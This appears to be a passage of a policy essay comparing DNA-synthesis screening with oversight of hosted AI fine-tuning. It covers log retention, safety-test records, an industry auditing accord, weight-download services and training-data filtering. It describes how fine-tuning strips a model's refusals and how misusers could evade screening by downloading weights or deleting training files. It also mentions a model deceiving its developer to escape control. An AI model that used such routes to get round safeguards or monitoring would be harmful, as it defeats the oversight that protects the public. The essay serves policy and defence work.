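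NIST's red-team tests under NSTM-6 will cover both screeners and suppliers, and both are necessary. Sending sequences to a screener tests its software, but a supplier's staff can still approve an order that the software flagged. When IFP's staff had a fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their coworking office, the software may well have recognised the sequence, but nobody asked the questions that should have followed. Only a test of the whole sale would expose that failure.

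Thorough tests cost money because they require many orders. A supplier that misses one hazardous order in ten has about a 59% chance of getting through a test of five such orders without a mistake, and about a 12% chance with 20. Sending 20 test orders a year to each of the world's 200 or so suppliers of gene-length DNA would mean 4,000 orders. If Congress gave NIST the $5 million a year in H.R. 3029, and NIST spent it all on these tests, it would have $1,250 per order. That might be enough for the DNA and the staff time, but NIST also has to write the standards and maintain the list of sequences.

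Keeping the test results confidential is a harder problem. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests by 2030. Even if the industry reaches that target, about 20 of those 200 suppliers would fail, and if their names were published, attackers would know where to order. The government's public list of approved suppliers could also accidentally reveal a failure if a company disappeared from it shortly after a test.

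NIST could avoid most of this by publishing only totals and privately giving a supplier a short deadline to fix the fault before removing the supplier from the list. Customers have less to fear from red-team tests than from reviews of past orders, because the tester supplies its own sequences and doesn't need to read theirs.

### What model providers watch and keep

A model provider can monitor its product after the sale, as OpenAI does with fine-tuned models. Microsoft also monitors its Azure AI services for abuse and can suspend customers who break its rules, but approved customers can opt out of having their prompts stored for human review.

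In 2025, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, while NSTM-6 will require DNA suppliers to keep their records almost a hundred times as long. OpenAI kept training files until the customer deleted them. An investigator starting two months after an incident might therefore find the training file but not the logged conversations, and a customer could delete the file to hide misuse.

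Model providers have no general duty to tell the authorities about a suspicious fine-tuning job. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the term covers only events such as a catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer to escape control. A file designed to weaken a model's safeguards wouldn't qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic occasionally publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse, but they choose which cases to describe.

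US law imposes one narrower duty that could apply to a training file. An online company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to a national clearinghouse, and since 2024 it must also preserve what it reported for a year. This would be a good model for dangerous fine-tuning jobs because the provider would keep evidence from suspicious cases without having to keep every customer's data.

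Investigators also have to distinguish the customer from whoever is using the account, because they could suspect the wrong person if they looked only at the account name. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using access keys stolen from paying customers to make its hosted image models produce harmful pictures. That case did not involve fine-tuning, but a thief with the right access could start a fine-tuning job in the same way.

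### Microsoft's record of the verdict

Microsoft's policy of keeping only the verdict of its safety test protects the customer. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' notes doesn't want extracts from them in a safety team's files, and European privacy law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A DNA sequence may be a valuable secret, but it seldom contains information about a patient, so keeping DNA orders for eight years is easier to justify than keeping training files that long.

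This policy makes misuse harder to investigate. Suppose that six months later one of the hospital's staff gets the model to explain how to make a poison. The test record would show only that the model passed, so Microsoft's investigators couldn't tell from it whether the test had missed a warning sign or the employee had found a new trick. If the hospital had deleted the model, they couldn't test it again either. The policy covers only the safety test, so Microsoft may have other evidence, such as the uploaded file or recent logs of the model's use.

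Microsoft could keep much more without keeping any of the hospital's data. It could record the score in each of its four categories, the number of questions and the version of the test, none of which would reveal anything about patients. It could also store a hash of the training file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the hospital later handed over a file, Microsoft could recompute the hash to check whether it was the file used for training. The hash wouldn't help if the hospital had lost the file or refused to produce it, so Microsoft would still need a way to preserve the file once it had a specific reason for suspicion.

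These few extra numbers would also let Microsoft review past jobs properly. If it learned that one version of its test was too lenient on violence, it could find every model that had narrowly passed that version and retest those first.

### The White House accord

In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

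Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord applies to companies training and deploying frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Under the accord, these companies should have controls that monitor the models during training and deployment, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks. An internal team should check the controls, the outside auditor should assess whether they work, and both should report to an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor's task is thus closest to NIST's tests of DNA suppliers, and doesn't include investigating individual customers.

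It is unclear whether the auditors will examine fine-tuning services. Neither Mascellino nor Reuters mentions fine-tuning, and the terms they report could be read either way. A fine-tuned model is a deployed model, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse that the auditor is supposed to assess. But a company could argue that an old model such as GPT-4.1 is no longer at the frontier. The better reading is that the terms cover fine-tuning, because an auditor who tested only the original model would learn little about the versions customers had changed.

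Even on that reading, the accord would cover only part of the market. OpenAI will stop accepting self-serve fine-tuning jobs six days after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft will continue to fine-tune OpenAI's models and Amazon's cloud service offers fine-tuning of Claude. Among the signatories, Google probably has the most for an auditor to examine, since businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through its cloud service in May.

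The companies have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor hired in December may start work before there are any standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Each company will also choose its own auditor, and the accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A DNA supplier that loses its approval under NSTM-6 will lose its federally funded customers, while an AI company that gets a bad audit will answer only to its own board, unless the auditor's findings become public. The signatories could make the commitment much more useful by publishing the overall result and what the auditor tested, including whether it looked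 at fine-tuned models.

### What a company can still undo

The table compares what each kind of audit can achieve once the customer has the product.

| Later check | DNA supplier | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Review of past sales | Finds other orders that the supplier should have refused | Finds weak models that the provider still hosts and can withdraw |
| Investigation of one customer | Stops further sales and helps the authorities look for the material | Stops further use of the model and, if logs remain, shows what people asked it |
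| Red-team test | Improves screening of future orders | Improves checks on future jobs, and on existing models if the provider tests them again |

A DNA supplier can't recall what it has shipped, but reporting the buyer to the police may still prevent harm. Turning pieces of DNA into a working virus takes skill and usually weeks of laboratory work, during which the police could find the buyer. A model's answer can be used immediately, and switching off the model only prevents further dangerous answers. A provider therefore gains more from checking its logs every day than from storing them for eight years.

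Switching off a model can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the provider switched off the console company's assistant because its safeguards were weak, thousands of players would lose their customer support. The provider could instead move them to the original model while it investigated, and they would probably notice only that the answers had become less specific to Xbox. A hospital might need more warning, because its staff could be relying on a format that the original model doesn't produce.

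Withdrawing a model stops its use only if the provider has the sole copy. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and put the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face disabled the downloads within days, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

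## Benchtop DNA machines and downloadable models

The people who kept copies of Kilcher's 4chan model could run it without asking anyone. Similarly, a laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without placing an order that a supplier would screen, and anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on their own computers, where no provider screens the job. The US government wants new DNA machines to have screening built in. Downloadable models have no equivalent, so it is doubtful how much checks on hosted fine-tuning jobs can achieve.

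A DNA supplier sees every sequence it makes, but a company that sells a synthesiser may deal with the customer only once and learn nothing about what the machine produces over the following years. It can verify the buyer, but someone else may end up using the machine, because researchers change jobs and laboratories sell old equipment. A developer that publishes a model's weights knows even less, since people can pass copies to one another without telling it.

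### Machines that need permission

HHS noted in 2023 that benchtop synthesisers were becoming more common in laboratories and changing the market. According to ASPR, HHS guidance that year recommended that manufacturers verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them. The 2024 framework also called for manufacturers to track legitimate use of their machines, including when a machine passes to a new user, as the Center for Health Security (2024) explained in a guide.

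NTI reports that NSTM-6 also requires a covered machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. If the biologist with a federal grant makes her fluorescent protein gene in her own laboratory, she will probably hardly notice the machine getting approval for the sequence before it starts. If she enters part of a dangerous virus's sequence, the screener can withhold approval, much as it would flag the same order at a DNA supplier.

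The policy also allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories will need this, for instance because security rules keep their equipment off the internet. But an offline machine can't receive an updated list of hazards or report a flagged job, and a list stored inside the machine would give its owner a copy to study. It would make sense for offline permission to expire unless the machine reconnects regularly.

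Like the rest of NSTM-6, the rule applies only to buyers with federal funding, and Gronvall objects that it leaves out the machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs, but 王 reports that it doesn't require them to. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to swap it for one that needs approval, unless the discount is large. Somebody planning to misuse a machine has even less reason. The number of older machines may also keep growing until October 2027, when the policy comes fully into force.

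The 2024 framework called for manufacturers to sell the special chemicals their machines need only to legitimate customers, including those who had bought a machine before the framework took effect. This would cover some machines already sold, but not those that run on ordinary chemicals, and manufacturers would check who the customer is, not what they are making. Any future rule should still include this provision, because it gives a manufacturer a regular reason to ask whether a laboratory that bought a machine in 2022 still has it.

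Older machines also complicate the 80% target Monrad and colleagues set for 2030, which covers sellers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers. A manufacturer could count towards that 80% while hundreds of its earlier machines ran without screening. For benchtop machines, the share of working machines that need approval would be a better measure.

### How good downloadable models are

A developer can't enforce the same kind of permission check on a downloaded model. A synthesiser is a physical product that runs the manufacturer's software and often uses the manufacturer's chemicals, whereas a model is a file of numbers that runs on the user's own computer. Developers can publish safety filters with the model, but the user decides whether to run them.

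On July 15, 2026, Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released a downloadable model called Inkling. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the model's intended uses. The company is selling customisation rather than top performance, and admits that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other downloadable models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Good downloadable models therefore also make later ones easier to build.

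The strongest hosted models are better than Inkling, but OpenAI's customers can't fine-tune them, so GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison. It came out 15 months before Inkling, and a customer who switched from it to Inkling would probably lose little capability and might well gain some. The comparison is less clear for GPT-5, which Microsoft fine-tunes for selected customers.

Hosted services are still easier to use than downloadable models. The largest downloadable models have around a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Even at one byte each, these would fill a terabyte of memory, while a good gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes. Anyone may download such a model, but to fine-tune it, most people would need to rent computers and know how to set them up. Smaller models are much easier to handle but less capable.

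### Services that hand over the weights

Some companies remove that difficulty by fine-tuning downloadable models for customers. Thinking Machines does this through its Tinker service. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 at the same time. Customers supply their own data and can write their own training procedure, while the company provides the computers. Because the procedure also affects the result, Thinking Machines would learn less from reading the data alone than would a provider that controls the whole process.

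Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), dated January 10, lets customers download the weights of certain open models, along with any modifications they have made. The company has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor use of the service, by software or by hand, and can suspend a customer who breaks its rules or creates a security risk. The terms and the attached acceptable use policy ban illegal, fraudulent and harmful uses, but neither mentions a safety test that a fine-tuned model must pass before download.

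Suspending a customer has limited effect once they have downloaded the model's weights. When an account closes normally, the company tries to keep the customer's weights downloadable for another 30 days. A customer expelled for breaking the rules doesn't get those 30 days, but could have downloaded the weights before being expelled.

Together AI, which also fine-tunes downloadable models, tells customers they can download the weights with a single command and use them outside its platform. There are good reasons to offer this. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, notes that scientists can share models they fine-tune through Together AI so that others can reproduce their work, which OpenAI's service doesn't allow. A hospital might also want to run its model on its own computers to keep patients' questions on site.

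Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between letting people query a model and releasing its weights. The provider can monitor use, keep safeguards in place and withdraw access. That description is fair when the weights stay with the provider, but it doesn't fit a Tinker customer who trains an open model and downloads it.

Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbids users to fine-tune or download the proprietary models offered through that service. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) extends its rules to downloaded copies and modified versions of Inkling. It prohibits using them to help create weapons capable of mass casualties or attempting to remove built-in safeguards. The policy may influence businesses that have lawyers, but the company cannot see what happens on other people's computers and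 mostly has to rely on others to report violations.

Tinker and its competitors should test fine-tuned models before handing them over, even though this would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download the original model and train it elsewhere. The test would mainly help customers who had accidentally weakened a model's refusals. If the virologist's influenza model had stopped refusing dangerous requests, she would want to know before sharing it with other laboratories. An AI audit like the one Egler and colleagues ran is cheap enough for these companies to include a report with every download.

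### Defences built in before release

A developer's last chance to limit misuse comes before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines accepts that a downloadable model's refusals are not a durable safeguard, so it also tested versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. In evaluations covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these versions gave no new help and performed about as well as existing downloadable models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI, which examined the same subjects.

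This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what a model can do for someone who misuses it. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Thinking Machines judged Inkling against the models people could already download, and found that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond theirs. Every developer can make the same argument, and the standard falls each time one of them releases a more dangerous model. A fixed limit on the capabilities of downloadable models would prevent that. The company says that matching existing models isn't enough by itself, and that it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. It plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping a release.

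Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the original training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, some on data without the documents a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats but performed normally on unrelated subjects. They also resisted extensive further training on the missing subject, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training.

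This resistance to fine-tuning is impressive, because fine-tuning quickly undoes most other safeguards. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation or through a search tool. Thinking Machines also warns that a more capable model might work out the missing facts for itself. It thinks biology is promising for filtering because much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model has to read somewhere. By the same reasoning, filtering will probably work less well for hacking, which depends more on general programming skill, and hardly at all for harassment, which requires no special knowledge.

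Filtering also makes models less useful to some legitimate users. The virologist would probably find a filtered model useless for some of her papers and need access to an unfiltered one. A provider could verify her and host that model without releasing the weights. Screening hosted jobs would then matter more, because the hosted model would have capabilities that the filtered, downloadable version lacks.

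### Is it still worth screening hosted jobs?

One argument against screening is that a customer whose job is rejected can download a model and train it without any checks, so screening moves misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. Suppose ten customers try to misuse a service and the provider stops six. If five of those six then succeed with a downloadable model, screening has prevented one case in ten while delaying many innocent customers.

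Avoiding screening is harder for someone ordering DNA, because they may not know which suppliers skip it, and each attempt risks a report to the FBI. Downloadable models are publicly known, and downloading one is ordinary behaviour. Even if every hosted service screened its fine-tuning jobs properly, an attacker could still download a model and fine-tune it without screening.

Screening can still prevent some misuse because most people take the easy route. Somebody who can upload a file to a website may not be able to rent a cluster of computers and run a training job on it, and some will give up. Screening is also more useful for a hosted model that is clearly better than anything downloadable. On that reasoning, Microsoft should screen fine-tuning jobs for GPT-5 much more strictly than jobs for the downloadable models it also fine-tunes.

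Neither argument applies to accidental damage. The console company isn't trying to evade the checks, and if its provider reports that the Xbox assistant has stopped refusing dangerous requests, the company will want to fix the problem. Testing the finished model is therefore worthwhile even if every deliberate attacker goes elsewhere. The displacement argument is a much stronger objection to refusing customers whose files merely look suspicious.

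How much screening does against deliberate misuse depends on how much more hosted models help with dangerous tasks than downloadable ones do, which researchers could measure. An independent body could repeat Thinking Machines' test with the best hosted models that customers can fine-tune, and compare them with the best downloadable models after removing the safeguards from both. A large gap would justify strict screening, but if the hosted models gave no more help, screening would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. The body would need to repeat the test whenever a major downloadable model came out.

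Ease of use would need a separate experiment. Researchers could ask people with ordinary programming skills to teach a model something harmless, such as the console company's style of answering, with half using a hosted service and half a downloadable model. If nearly everyone in both groups succeeded within a day, any extra difficulty of using a downloadable model would probably do little to deter misuse. Both groups should have AI coding assistants, since these may already have removed much of the difficulty.

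The hardest thing to find out is what people do after a provider refuses them. Providers could at least report how many rejected customers revise their file and how many never return. When investigators find that someone has misused a fine-tuned model, they could record whether the model was hosted or downloaded and whether a provider had already refused that person. OpenAI's January 2027 deadline will force its remaining customers to choose between another host, a downloadable model and giving up fine-tuning. A survey of their choices would show how much trouble honest businesses will take to keep a fine-tuned model, though an attacker may take more.
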